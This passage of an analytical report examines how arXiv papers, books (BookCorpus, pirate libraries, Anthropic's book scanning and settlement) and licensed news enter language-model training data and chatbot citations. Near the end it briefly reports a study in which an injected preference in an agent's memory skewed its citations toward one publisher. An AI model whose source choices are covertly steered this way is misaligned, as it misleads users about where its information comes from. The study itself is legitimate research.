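arXiv lets readers report unchecked AI output in papers that it released without noticing, according to CERN Courier, so some of these papers probably get past its checks. Gault quotes arXiv as seeing a marked increase in dense, AI-written papers, but that describes what authors submit, not what arXiv posts.

The pipelines for Comma and Gupta's model took arXiv papers in bulk and didn't check whether references were real, so a bad paper with a suitable licence and a clean source file would probably have been included. Still, a paper's presence on arXiv doesn't establish that any model trained on it.

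Both LLaMA's pipeline and Gupta's delete bibliographies, which removes most fake references but leaves the sentences that relied on them. The model then trains on unsupported claims without the one part of the paper that would have revealed the problem if someone had checked it.

arXiv's new penalty has a similar limitation. The Next Web points out that it will miss authors who use language models to write plausible but false claims or to invent data. Singh (2025) makes a related point about presentation, which used to be some guide to the care behind a paper and no longer is. A quality classifier that rewards clear, technical prose would presumably have the same trouble as a moderator reading an abstract.

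Some open corpora contain less AI-assisted writing because their arXiv papers are older. The arXiv papers in Olmo 3 stop in April 2023, and Kandpal and colleagues collected theirs in late 2024, before submissions doubled. A developer who downloads arXiv today gets far more AI-assisted writing, though some of it is good.

Gault reports that arXiv is also seeing more narrow papers and more authors splitting one study into several articles. Even if these papers are all accurate, they may repeat much of the same material. Microsoft AI suspected that two science sources with little variety had held back its larger models. Developers may therefore have reason to filter arXiv more strictly as it grows, as the company did with scientific documents in mid-training.

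### One paper among millions

Comma's published figures allow a rough estimate of what a single preprint contributes. Full arXiv papers supplied 2.9% of a trillion training tokens, or 29 billion. Six passes means that the collection held about 4.8 billion tokens, and it contained about 304,000 papers:

tokens per paper = 4.8 billion ÷ 304,000 ≈ 16,000

training tokens per paper = 16,000 × 6 ≈ 95,000

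An average paper was therefore about 0.0003% of the full-text arXiv data and about one ten-millionth of everything Comma trained on. Someone who posted two openly licensed papers a month, the most arXiv now allows, would have 24 papers after a year. Those papers would make up 0.008% of the arXiv text in a collection the size of Comma's.

These numbers depend heavily on the paper's licence. If an abstract is about 250 tokens long, a paper without an open licence would have supplied 1,500 training tokens (250 × 6) through the arXiv collections, and the same paper under an open licence would have supplied more than 60 times as many.

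A ten-millionth of the training text adds very little to what a model sees about a well-covered subject, but it could be a large part of what the model sees about a new theorem or method, as with an obscure Wikipedia article. If the method becomes popular, later papers will describe it in other words, and some will criticize it.

arXiv's growth will probably reduce the contribution of each paper. At 42,000 a month, and if moderators accepted nearly all of them, arXiv would double in size in about six years. At an unchanged sampling weight, a paper that would have appeared six times would then appear three.

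## Published books and self-publishing

Books are much longer than preprints. In BookCorpus, an early collection that many language models trained on, the average book had about 89,000 words, or 119,000 tokens. The average arXiv paper in the Common Pile has about 16,000 tokens. Developers also tend to make more passes over books than over web text. Anyone can publish a book through an online retailer, so self-publishing seems to be a way to put any text into a favoured source without persuading an editor or a moderator.

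Self-publishing got books into at least one influential training collection. Since then, developers have also obtained books from pirate libraries, print sellers, university scans and licences with publishers, and each source supplies different books.

### BookCorpus

Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT introduced BookCorpus in 2015. They were trying to match scenes in films with passages in novels and needed a lot of prose to train their models, so they downloaded free books of more than 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own e-books. Google later trained BERT on BookCorpus and Wikipedia, and OpenAI used BookCorpus to train its first GPT model.

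The collection's creators said little about its contents. Bandy and Vincent (2021) obtained the files for *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* and found only 7,185 different books among the 11,038 reported. They also found 98 empty files and 655 that were shorter than the 20,000-word minimum, probably because they were truncated.

The duplicates arose because the creators kept one folder per genre and put a copy of each book in every genre it was listed under. Of the 7,185 books, 2,930 appeared more than once and six appeared five times. Authors seem to have chosen the genres themselves. Unless a developer removed the copies, a novel listed as romance, young adult and science fiction would have appeared in training three times as often as one listed only as romance.

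Romance made up 26% of BookCorpus, compared with 16% of the books on Smashwords in 2021. Another 600 files were in a folder for vampire stories. Nearly all the genre folders were for fiction, and Bandy and Vincent say the collection was not a significant source of nonfiction. A free self-published novel was therefore probably more likely to be included than a free book on tax policy.

A few writers supplied much of the text. The most productive 10% of authors had written 59% of the words in the free books on Smashwords in April 2021. Bandy and Vincent estimate that about 3,490 authors contributed to BookCorpus, but they swapped two digits in the number of books. The corrected estimate is about 3,200.

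None of these authors had agreed to let their books be used for AI training, and many had included notices forbidding redistribution. Bandy and Vincent matched 2,680 of the books to current listings and found that 406 were no longer free, though the copies researchers already had still included them.

In 2020, a programmer rebuilt BookCorpus with 17,868 books from Smashwords, a self-publishing site. Gao and colleagues added this version to the Pile and gave it 1.5 passes, the same as Books3, which contained commercially published books. This is probably the best evidence for the self-publishing loophole, because it meant that a novel nobody had bought would appear in training as often as a bestseller.

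### Undisclosed collections and pirate libraries

OpenAI has never published the titles in Books1 and Books2, the two book collections used for GPT-3. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) says that GPT-3 trained on BookCorpus, and some people have used the name Books1 for the 2020 rebuild of BookCorpus. But all the free books that Bandy and Vincent found on Smashwords came to 1.77 billion words, or about 2.4 billion tokens, and Books1 alone was five times that size. Even if OpenAI used all of those books, most of GPT-3's book text must have come from elsewhere.

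Books3, which is better documented, held 196,640 books assembled from unauthorised copies. Meta trained the first three generations of its Llama models on it, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Online copies of the dataset were removed after complaints of copyright infringement.

*Stacked from One* (2026), a paper on helping models handle longer inputs, reports that models did worse at predicting text when their continued training left out Books3. Expert writing may explain the difference, as the paper suggests, but books also give models practice with very long documents, which matters a great deal for models meant to handle long inputs. The result is therefore better evidence that books are useful than that expert writing makes them useful.

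Larger collections came from shadow libraries, websites that share books and papers without permission. *MajinBook* (2025) gives a short history. Library Genesis (LibGen) began around 2008 and was mainly a Russian-language archive until 2011, when it absorbed a large international collection. Z-Library started in 2009, and Anna's Archive, which indexes and copies both, appeared in 2022. By early 2025, the LibGen and Z-Library catalogues listed a total of 77.6 million items, though they overlap.

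These libraries have no editors in the usual sense. A book gets in because someone has a copy and uploads it, so popular books and expensive textbooks probably have a better chance than a self-published title with ten readers. LibGen does hold books from many small publishers as well as the major ones, according to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*

### How Anthropic bought and scanned books

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in 2024, and the case produced the most detailed public account of how an AI company collects books. Much of that account is in the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. An Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million books from LibGen that June. In July 2022, the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library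 Mirror (PiLiMi).

Anthropic later became uneasy about training on pirated books. In February 2024, it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey asked major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of print books, many of them used, in bulk from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

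Anthropic did not train on every book it owned. Engineers checked the books and their catalogue entries for each book's language and subject and whether its author was famous. They then copied the sets they thought best for training and kept revising them. The order describes two models trained on different selections of scanned books, each only a fraction of the total. It also says that Anthropic came to value books with well-organised facts and good writing, of the kind "an editor would approve of".

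For an author's book to be used in training, the company has to buy it, and then an engineer has to include it in a particular model's mixture. The share of self-published books is not public for either step. Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing the make-up of its training mixtures, but withdrew it in April 2025.

### The fair-use ruling and the settlement

Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 that Anthropic's training on the authors' books was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He also allowed Anthropic to scan books, because it was only replacing paper copies it had bought with digital ones. But he ruled that the company had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies.

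The ruling makes buying and scanning look like a fairly safe way to get books in the United States, but the law is still uncertain. The ruling comes from a single trial court, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it. Two days after the ruling, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in a similar case, but suggested that training on books without permission would often be illegal.

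The settlement covers only the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the files unless the law requires it to keep them. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or an ASIN (Amazon's product number) and a US copyright registration. The registration had to be made within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication.

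Under these conditions, roughly 482,000 books qualified out of about seven million downloaded copies. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) explains that many of the rest were duplicates, foreign editions, or books with late or missing registrations. According to Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* (2026), the registration rule was the main reason writers missed out. Self-published authors whose books qualified receive the whole payment, while other authors usually share it with a publisher.

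The court gave final approval to the settlement on 20 July 2026. By then, owners had claimed about 91% of the qualifying books, each worth about $3,000 under the settlement, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website in November, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected to go out in the week of 23 November. The rest is due after Anthropic's last payment into the fund, which it must make by late September 2027.

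The court's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* records Anthropic's statement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any model it released commercially, although news reports often say that it trained Claude on these pirated books. According to the fair-use order, Anthropic trained various models on parts of both collections. Both can be true if those models were never released commercially. Anthropic's statement does not cover Books3 or the scanned print books, so it does not establish how much either contributed to Claude. A book's presence on the list of qualifying books is therefore evidence that Anthropic downloaded it, but much weaker evidence that Claude learned from it.

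### Library scans and publishers' licences

Developers who want to avoid copyright disputes can use old books. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) presents a collection of Harvard Library books scanned as part of the Google Books project. Microsoft and OpenAI supported the collection with gifts. The scans cover 1,075,899 volumes in more than 250 languages. The first release contains the 983,004 volumes identified as public domain, which total 242 billion tokens.

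An average volume in the collection has about 246,000 tokens, twice as many as a book in BookCorpus. According to Library Learning Space, the nineteenth century is the best-represented period, with works on literature, philosophy, law and agriculture. Librarians chose these books for their readers long before language models existed, so nobody could have written one to influence a model, and someone who has just finished a book can't use the collection to do so. In the United States, a new work by a named author also stays in copyright for 70 years after the author's death.

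Licences can cover recent books. In November 2024, HarperCollins confirmed that it had licensed some of its older nonfiction titles to an AI company, which Bloomberg identified as Microsoft. Each author could accept or refuse. The reported price was $5,000 per title for three years, split equally between author and publisher.

Scanning a print book is much cheaper than licensing one. According to the fair-use order, Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of print books, which suggests a price in the tens of dollars per copy or less. A licence can still be worth the extra cost if it includes clean digital files or protects the developer from lawsuits. But a price of $5,000 per title gives a developer good reason to choose carefully, and a publisher's catalogue is a convenient place to do so. A self-published author would have to negotiate alone or use a licensing service, and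 would still need a developer who wanted the book.

### Books in recent mixtures

Some recent open models use few or no commercially published books. Neither the four sources for OPEN-1B nor the main pretraining sources listed for *Olmo 3* include a book collection. The Common Pile's licence rule excludes most books in print.

Microsoft AI uses books but reports them in a single category with journals. That category had about 0.6 trillion tokens, which the company sampled for 1.65 passes, making up 3.1% of the training mixture. If the category were all books of the average length in BookCorpus, it would contain about five million. The true number is probably much lower, because journals could account for a large part of the tokens.

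The company removes duplicates from this category, including books with matching titles, so a second edition may replace the first. It also uses its quality labels to set the mixture, so some books may have had more than 1.65 passes and others fewer.

### Does the self-publishing loophole still exist?

Almost anyone can still publish a book. Amazon doesn't charge for uploads to its self-publishing service or judge the writing. In September 2023, after a rise in AI-generated books, it limited each account to three new titles a day. That allows over a thousand a year, while arXiv now allows 24 submissions a year. The limit hinders someone trying to publish thousands of machine-written books, but not an ordinary author. Amazon also requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text to it.

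A self-published title also counts as a book for many purposes. An Amazon product number was enough to qualify a book for the Anthropic settlement, if the author had registered the copyright in time. But developers usually sort text by how they obtained it. If an author posts a book as a PDF on a personal website, Microsoft AI would probably treat it as a web PDF, a category that got 0.53 passes. The text would get the rate for books only if it came from one of the company's book providers.

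The argument is weakest on whether the book would enter a collection that developers use:

| Route | Who or what selects the books | Prospects for a new self-published book |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus and its 2020 rebuild | Rules on price, length and language | Good at the time, but both collections are closed |
| Pirate libraries | People who upload files | Possible, but probably dependent on demand, and legally risky for developers |
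| Purchased print books | Buyers, then engineers | Possible for a print edition, with no figures available |
| Library scans | Librarians and copyright law | None for many decades |
| Licences | Publishers, developers and often authors | Probably low without a publisher |

BookCorpus included self-published books because they were free to download from a single site. Most authors who self-publish today want to sell their books, so a crawler visiting a retailer's page usually finds a description and perhaps a sample chapter, but not the full text, which readers have to buy.

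Bulk buying of print books is now the most plausible way for self-published books to enter pretraining data. A company that wants every book in the world might order self-published titles from a distributor's catalogue. But many exist only as e-books, which a scanning operation would miss. Others are printed on demand, so few used copies exist to buy. If engineers then favour famous authors or edited writing, self-published books are at a further disadvantage, although some would do well on writing quality alone.

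Filters for AI-generated text may remove other books. Microsoft AI runs a detector on web pages but does not mention one among its steps for books. Detectors make mistakes, so they may also remove books written without AI.

A count of self-published titles in a current training collection would help. Microsoft AI does not name its providers, and the Anthropic order gives no breakdown by publisher. Researchers can search the settlement's list of qualifying books by publisher, so they could use it to estimate how many self-published books were in LibGen and PiLiMi. The estimate would be too low, because many self-published authors never register their copyright. It would also cover only the downloads from 2021 and 2022, not the print books that Anthropic bought later.

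Even without such a count, we can calculate how likely a self-published book's inclusion must be for it to get more expected training passes than the same text posted online. On average, Microsoft AI makes three times as many passes over books as over web text. If the web version were certain to pass every filter, the book would need a better than one-in-three chance of entering the book collection. If the web version had only a typical English page's one-in-sixteen chance, the book would need a chance of just over 2%.

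Authors can often sell a book and also offer it free on the web, but not always. Amazon's KDP Select programme, which makes e-books available to Kindle Unlimited subscribers, requires the digital edition to be exclusive to Amazon. An author who enrols a book therefore can't keep a free copy online for crawlers to collect.

Even a book included in the training data makes up a far smaller share of it than it once did. An average BookCorpus book was about one part in 37,000 of the text in BERT's corpus. In MAI-Base-1, a book of the same length, repeated for 1.65 passes, would supply about one part in 150 million of the training tokens.

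## Data licences and news publishers

News publishers, academic journals and discussion sites usually license their text in bulk, with one contract covering thousands or millions of pieces by different people, who rarely take part in the negotiations. Many of these contracts seem to be mainly about what a chatbot can show in its answers, though press reports often call them training deals.

### What a licence can allow

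A licence can let a developer train models on a publisher's archive, new articles as they appear, or both. It can also let a chatbot retrieve articles when a user asks a question and show excerpts or summaries, usually with a link. If a contract covers only retrieval and excerpts, the publisher's text can affect answers while the contract lasts, but the model isn't trained on it.

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, has sold different rights to different companies. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that AP agreed in 2023 to license its archive to OpenAI, and that Google announced in January 2025 that AP would supply a real-time feed for its Gemini assistant. In November 2026, Anthropic paid AP for polling data that Claude could use on the night of the US midterm elections. The deal was reportedly Anthropic's first with a digital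 news publisher, and the reports do not mention AP's archive. Training a large model takes much longer than one night, so Claude could only have given users up-to-the-minute polling data by retrieving it.

AP's agreement with Apple later that month also seems to be for answering users' questions. AP (2026) describes it as making AP's news available to users of Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant, and does not mention training. Apple says it will integrate "past and real-time reporting" from several publishers into the assistant's responses. Those responses will link to the sources, according to Reuters' *Apple Taps News Publishers to Power Responses From Siri AI* (2026). Access to past reporting therefore does not by itself show that a company will train on it.

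### The main agreements since 2024

The companies' announcements of these deals are often vague about training. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) says that OpenAI can display current and archived articles from News Corp titles, including *The Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post* and *The Times* of London, in answers and use them "to enhance its products". That could include training a model, but the announcement does not use the word "training".

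Meta's agreements are even harder to classify. In December 2025, it signed seven with publishers including CNN, Fox News, USA Today and the magazine company People Inc. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, writes that the deals were meant to incorporate the publishers' content into Llama, Meta's language model. That could mean training on the content or letting the model look it up. A People Inc. executive has called its deal "all-you-can-eat flat access", which describes how Meta pays but not how it uses the text. News Corp's three-year deal with Meta became public in March 2026.

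Condé Nast, which publishes *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*, is the latest to join them. Its departing chief executive told staff about a multi-year deal with Meta at an internal meeting, according to two people who spoke to Davies's publication, Digiday. The terms are not public. A consultant Davies quotes thinks Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features, which would be another case of licensed text being used in answers.

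*The New York Times* has a clearer agreement with Amazon, from May 2025. Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that Amazon can show summaries and short excerpts in products such as its Alexa assistant, and can also train its models on the newspaper's content. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) gives the reported price as $20 million to $25 million a year.

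Discussion sites have sold similar combinations of rights. Reddit gave Google access to a live feed of its posts in early 2024, and Google mentioned both displaying the posts and training on them in its announcement. OpenAI announced a deal with Reddit that May, saying the feed would help its tools understand and showcase posts, especially on recent topics. This wording leaves open whether OpenAI would train on the posts.

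OpenAI's agreement with Stack Overflow, also from May 2024, covers using the site's content to improve OpenAI's models and crediting the site in ChatGPT. Some contributors tried to delete their answers in protest, but Stack Overflow restored them and suspended some accounts. The contributors had already published their answers under an open licence, so Stack Overflow was probably selling convenient access and cooperation more than permission.

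The Wikimedia Foundation sells a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Wikipedia's text is already free to reuse, so customers pay for fast, reliable and well-organised copies of it. A subscription could give a developer fresher articles, but it doesn't require the developer to give Wikipedia more weight in training.

Few announcements distinguish training on an archive from training on new material, so the table combines them:

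| Agreement | Training | Retrieval or excerpts | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google (2024) | Yes | Yes | $60 million a year |
| Reddit and OpenAI (2024) | Unclear | Yes | Undisclosed |
| Stack Overflow and OpenAI (2024) | Apparently | Yes, with credit | Undisclosed |
| Wikimedia Enterprise | Open licence already permits reuse | Open licence already permits reuse | Mostly undisclosed |
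| Journal publishers (from 2024) | Yes | Varies | Mostly undisclosed |
| News Corp and OpenAI (2024) | Unclear | Yes, for new and archived articles | $250 million over five years |
| *New York Times* and Amazon (2025) | Yes | Yes | $20–25 million a year |
| News Corp and Meta (2026) | Unclear | Probably | Up to $50 million a year |
| Condé Nast and Meta (2026) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
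| AP and Anthropic (2026) | Not mentioned | Yes, for polling data | Undisclosed |
| AP and Apple (2026) | Not mentioned | Yes, for new and past reporting | Undisclosed |

Journal publishers have been the most open about licensing text for training. Ithaka S+R, a research organisation that works with universities and libraries, started a public list of these deals in 2024. It found no standard terms, and it was unclear whether authors could opt out or how a retraction would be reflected in a model already trained on the paper.

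Publishers who commented on the list at The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, described some terms they had seen. One had received assurances that the AI company would use the text only "for learning purposes", but did not know how anyone would check. Another described a two-year contract that then renewed annually. The AI company had to delete the text when its agreement with the aggregator supplying it ended. These are informal comments, and other contracts may differ. Deleting the text would keep it out of later models, but an existing model would retain whatever it had learned.

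### Counting the deals

Rob Kelly, who hosts a show about media and AI and once ran a magazine publisher's licensing business, has recorded 99 AI licensing deals. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). By September 2026, roughly 40% to 50% of deals emphasised training, and retrieval was catching up.

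This probably reflects a real change, but the two figures measure different things. The deal between *The New York Times* and Amazon, for example, includes training even if Amazon mainly wants the excerpts. Suppose 85% of deals allowed training in both years, but half of those in the later year were mainly about retrieval. Training would then be the emphasis in about 43% of the later deals, although the share allowing it had not changed.

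Other counts cover different kinds of deal. OtterlyAI and PressRanger, which sell marketing and public-relations software, counted 91 deals with news publishers up to July 2026. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) counts about 280 deals between AI companies and copyright holders of all kinds. It presents such deals as a move from indiscriminate scraping to training on licensed text, which may be true of some, but the AP agreements with Anthropic and Apple fit this description poorly.

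*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73 public deals, including 26 for news, 15 for academic text and 14 for user posts. OpenAI was the buyer in 24. The price was not public for 57 deals, and only six deals mentioned sharing revenue with the people who created the material.

Published prices can mislead because some cover several years. Reddit's stock-market prospectus gives $203 million as the total value of data licences lasting two to three years, but Jia and colleagues write that Reddit had "banked" that amount by early 2024. News Corp's $250 million from OpenAI comes to $50 million a year. Kelly points out that this is nearly all profit, since News Corp has already paid to produce the articles.

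The price of a licence is weak evidence of how heavily a developer trains on the text. Jia and colleagues found that publishers often accept a lump sum, apparently with no extra payment for retraining. A developer that pays a flat fee owes the same amount whether it trains on an archive ten times or never. The British newspaper group Reach has a usage-based deal covering Amazon's Nova model and Alexa, but how Amazon measures usage is not public.

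Licensing deals have mostly left out small publishers. Press Gazette found that OpenAI's deals heavily favoured large English-language publishers in Europe and North America. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) argues that large publishers can use their size to negotiate payment, while small sites struggle to charge for their text or protect it. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are in the worst position, because the large ones have lawyers and the small ones mostly want people to discover them.

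### Refusals, lawsuits and SPUR

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles without permission. As of 2 November 2026, the newspaper and other news publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether this was fair use, in a case that covers 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The US government supports OpenAI's position and told the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The publishers have asked the judge to reject that argument because they think it would let technology companies copy entire articles freely (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

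The Wikimedia Foundation has asked to file a brief that supports neither side. It argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If courts adopt this view, developers will have to pay publishers to use their pages in answers, but not to train on them. That prospect may help explain the shift in Kelly's figures, though developers also have a practical reason to pay for current news, because a model can't contain news published after it was trained.

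Some publishers sue one AI company while licensing their text to another. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI and Perplexity, an AI search company, but has a licence with Amazon. USA Today's publisher sued OpenAI in October 2026, less than a year after its deal with Meta. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, accusing it of scraping posts without a licence. Lawsuits can also end in licences. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled with OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement, and Kelly expects *The New York Times* to do the same.

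In February 2026, the BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Telegraph* and Sky News founded the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR). It had over 80 members by October, including *The New York Times*. Members still negotiate their own licences (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*), but SPUR writes shared rules and technical standards for them. The first standard gives AI companies a way to record when they retrieve an article, use it in an answer, cite it or display it, and to send those records to the publisher. These records would help a publisher charge for retrieval, but they would not show how many passes a developer had made over its archive during training.

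### Do licences bring editorial influence?

One worry about these deals is that a news company could influence a model's views by licensing its archive. For this to happen through training, the contract would have to cover training or at least lead the developer to train on the text. The licence would also have to add text the model would otherwise have seen less often or not at all. The developer would have to give that text enough weight to matter, and the outlet's choice of subjects or political slant would have to affect what the model learned.

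The contracts only partly support this argument. Amazon's agreement with *The New York Times* and many journal licences cover training, while the two AP deals from November 2026 apparently do not. It is unclear whether the largest news deals do. A developer whose contract lacks training rights may still have trained on the articles if it considers training fair use. Media executives cited by Ehsan said Anthropic took that view of publishers' content before its AP deal.

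In the announcement, News Corp agreed to share "journalistic expertise" to help ensure high standards across OpenAI's products, which could mean advice on sourcing, corrections or the display of news. Nothing in the announcement gives News Corp a say over training data or the content of answers, though the full contract is not public.

### Text that a model would not otherwise see

Much of the journalism that developers license was in training data before the licences existed. The BBC and the *Guardian* were already the two most common sites in OpenWebText in 2019. Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT misrepresents publisher content* reports that when ChatGPT launched, publishers learned that OpenAI had scraped their articles without asking and used them to train its models. Licensing the same articles later may reduce a developer's legal risk without adding much text to its training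 data.

A licence is more likely to give a developer new text if that text is behind a paywall, predates the web or has only ever existed in a database. Subscription journals are a good example, as are newspapers that have started blocking AI crawlers, at least for articles published since then. AP is a weaker example because its stories appear on many other news sites. A developer would need to find only one of those sites to collect a story, though deduplication might leave just one copy of it.

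Other outlets repeat the facts in a news article. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on BBC news and found that most relied on sources other than the BBC when they answered correctly. A publisher can therefore keep its wording out of a chatbot's answer while the facts it reported still appear. Likewise, a licence may add an outlet's wording to a corpus that already contains most of the facts in its articles.

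We can use the average rates for MAI-Base-1 to estimate how much a licence might increase an article's expected exposures. Suppose an article on an open news site has an even chance of getting through the web filters. At 0.55 passes for web text, it has about 0.28 expected exposures. A licence that guarantees inclusion at the same rate doubles this to 0.55. If the developer instead samples licensed news as often as books and journals, the figure rises to 1.65, six times the original. An article that no crawler could reach starts at zero, apart from any copies elsewhere.

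### The weight of a licensed archive

No major developer is known to have published a sampling weight for licensed news, so nobody outside these companies can say which of those rates is realistic. Microsoft AI says that it trains on licensed data and lists news among its materials, but its table of passes has no row for licensed data or news. The company traces all its pretraining data to web pages, PDFs, books and journals, and GitHub, so any licensed news must be in one of those groups. Its agreements with suppliers also include confidentiality terms.

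A rough calculation suggests that even a large news archive makes up only a small part of a modern training run. The lawsuit against OpenAI involves 10.8 million works from several publishers. If they average 1,000 tokens each, which is an assumption, they total about 11 billion tokens. One pass over them would be 0.04% of a 30-trillion-token run, and eight passes, the most that Microsoft AI allowed for any dataset, would be 0.3%.

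A developer pays the same fee for an archive however often it uses the articles, so repeating them is worthwhile only if that improves the model. Microsoft AI tests individual datasets by training a small model on a mixture that is half new text, then measuring how well the model predicts held-out text. Code counts for half of the company's overall score, so news would probably have to do very well on general knowledge to get a high weight.

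Even a source with a small sampling weight can matter on a narrow subject. A regional newspaper might supply most of the training text about a local council or a bankrupt factory. Its choice of which events to report could then affect which facts the model learns, even if the paper has no noticeable political slant.

### Whether slant passes into a model

The best evidence that media control can affect a model through training comes from studies of state media, not licensed newspapers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of government influence on models' answers. In a comparison across countries, models were more favourable to governments when answering in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The researchers acknowledge that this result is correlational. They also studied China in more detail. In two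 audits of commercial models, they found that questions in Chinese got more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions than the same questions in English.

These results make it plausible that a slant in the training text can reach a model's answers. But the audits of commercial models can't separate the effect of state media from other differences between Chinese and English text. A government that controls the press can suppress critical articles as well as publish favourable ones, so a model's answers may also reflect the absence of criticism. A newspaper that licenses its articles can add them to a corpus but, unlike such a government, can't remove articles by its competitors.

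State media can also make up a much larger part of the available text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found 118 million state-media articles in the web corpus FineWeb. They made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. No English-language publisher is likely to have a share of English text close to that. FineWeb is taken from the open web, so a state that wants to influence models may do better to publish freely than to sell a licence.

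Most large AI companies also license from outlets with different politics. Meta has agreements with both CNN and Fox News, and OpenAI's partners include *The Atlantic* as well as the owner of the *New York Post*. The outlets' partisan slants may partly offset each other, but features they share will not. If nearly all of them are large, commercial and English-speaking, a model that relies more heavily on their archives would be trained on more text about the subjects and places they cover. That seems a more likely result of current licensing than the model reflecting any one owner's opinions.

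### Do chatbots favour partner outlets?

Publishers and developers mostly describe the benefits of these deals in terms of the answers chatbots give. In a January 2025 statement, quoted by the marketing firm Foundation, OpenAI said that its partnerships let ChatGPT's search feature show selected summaries and excerpts with links, and that any publication could choose to take part in its search system. According to Nieman Lab, OpenAI had also offered publishers "priority placement" in conversations. In Nieman Lab's 2024 tests, however, ChatGPT could not reliably link to even the partners' most notable stories.

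Several later studies found that ChatGPT often cites OpenAI's partners. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* found that partners received more than a quarter of ChatGPT's news citations, and that seven of the ten most-cited news sites in the study were partners. BuzzStream, which sells marketing software, warns that this may only mean that OpenAI signed deals with popular outlets.

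OtterlyAI and PressRanger tried to deal with this problem by comparing AI search products. In June 2026, pages from OpenAI's partners averaged 10.2 citations each on ChatGPT, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from news publishers without a licence. But the partners' advantage was almost as large, at 46%, across all seven products in the study. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from something that raises citations on several products, such as the size of the publisher.

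On ChatGPT, pages from publishers that had signed only with OpenAI received 112% more citations than unlicensed pages, but on the other products they received only 45% more on average. Their extra advantage on ChatGPT was therefore about 46% (2.12 divided by 1.45). Google's and Perplexity's partners had no such advantage on those companies' own products. OpenAI may favour its partners, or the partners may supply their articles in a form that ChatGPT's search handles better. The study covers one month, counts only pages that received at least one citation, and shows an association rather than a cause.

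This effect mostly involves consumer advice rather than news, so a deal may help a company's product reviews more than its editorials. Lists of the best products, buying guides, money advice and product reviews accounted for 58.8% of the citations to licensed publishers, while dated news articles accounted for 5.1%.

Blocking crawlers also seems to have a large effect on which publishers chatbots cite. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) found that ChatGPT used GB News, Al Jazeera and *Marie Claire* more than the BBC as news sources. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* found that Grok 4 cited BBC articles in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet cited them in at most 0.2%. The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action over scraping, so these differences probably depend more on which companies respect its restrictions than on how much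 each model learned from the BBC in training.

Early tests also call for caution. When Poynter (2024) tried an OpenAI search prototype on questions about the US election, few links led to newsrooms without an OpenAI deal. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute told Poynter that such accounts were anecdotal, but that he would not be surprised if the system mostly linked to partners, since the deals probably included permission to display their articles.

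An AI agent's choice of sources can change easily without any training. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), researchers added a preference for one publisher to an agent's memory, the notes it consults while working. The publisher then appeared among the first three citations in 33 to 39 more answers per 100. With GPT-6 Luna, that share rose from 8% to 58% for a right-leaning publisher. A developer could presumably use a similar instruction to favour its partners, though the study does not show that any developer has.

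None of these citation studies can detect an effect of training. A better test would be to switch off search and ask models about events that only one outlet had covered, comparing models trained before and after the developer licensed that outlet's archive. The comparison would show whether the later models answered more accurately and whether they were more likely to repeat the outlet's framing. Apparently nobody has published such a test for a licensed newspaper, and an outsider would struggle to run one without knowing when the developer first trained on the archive.

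## What repeated exposure does to a model

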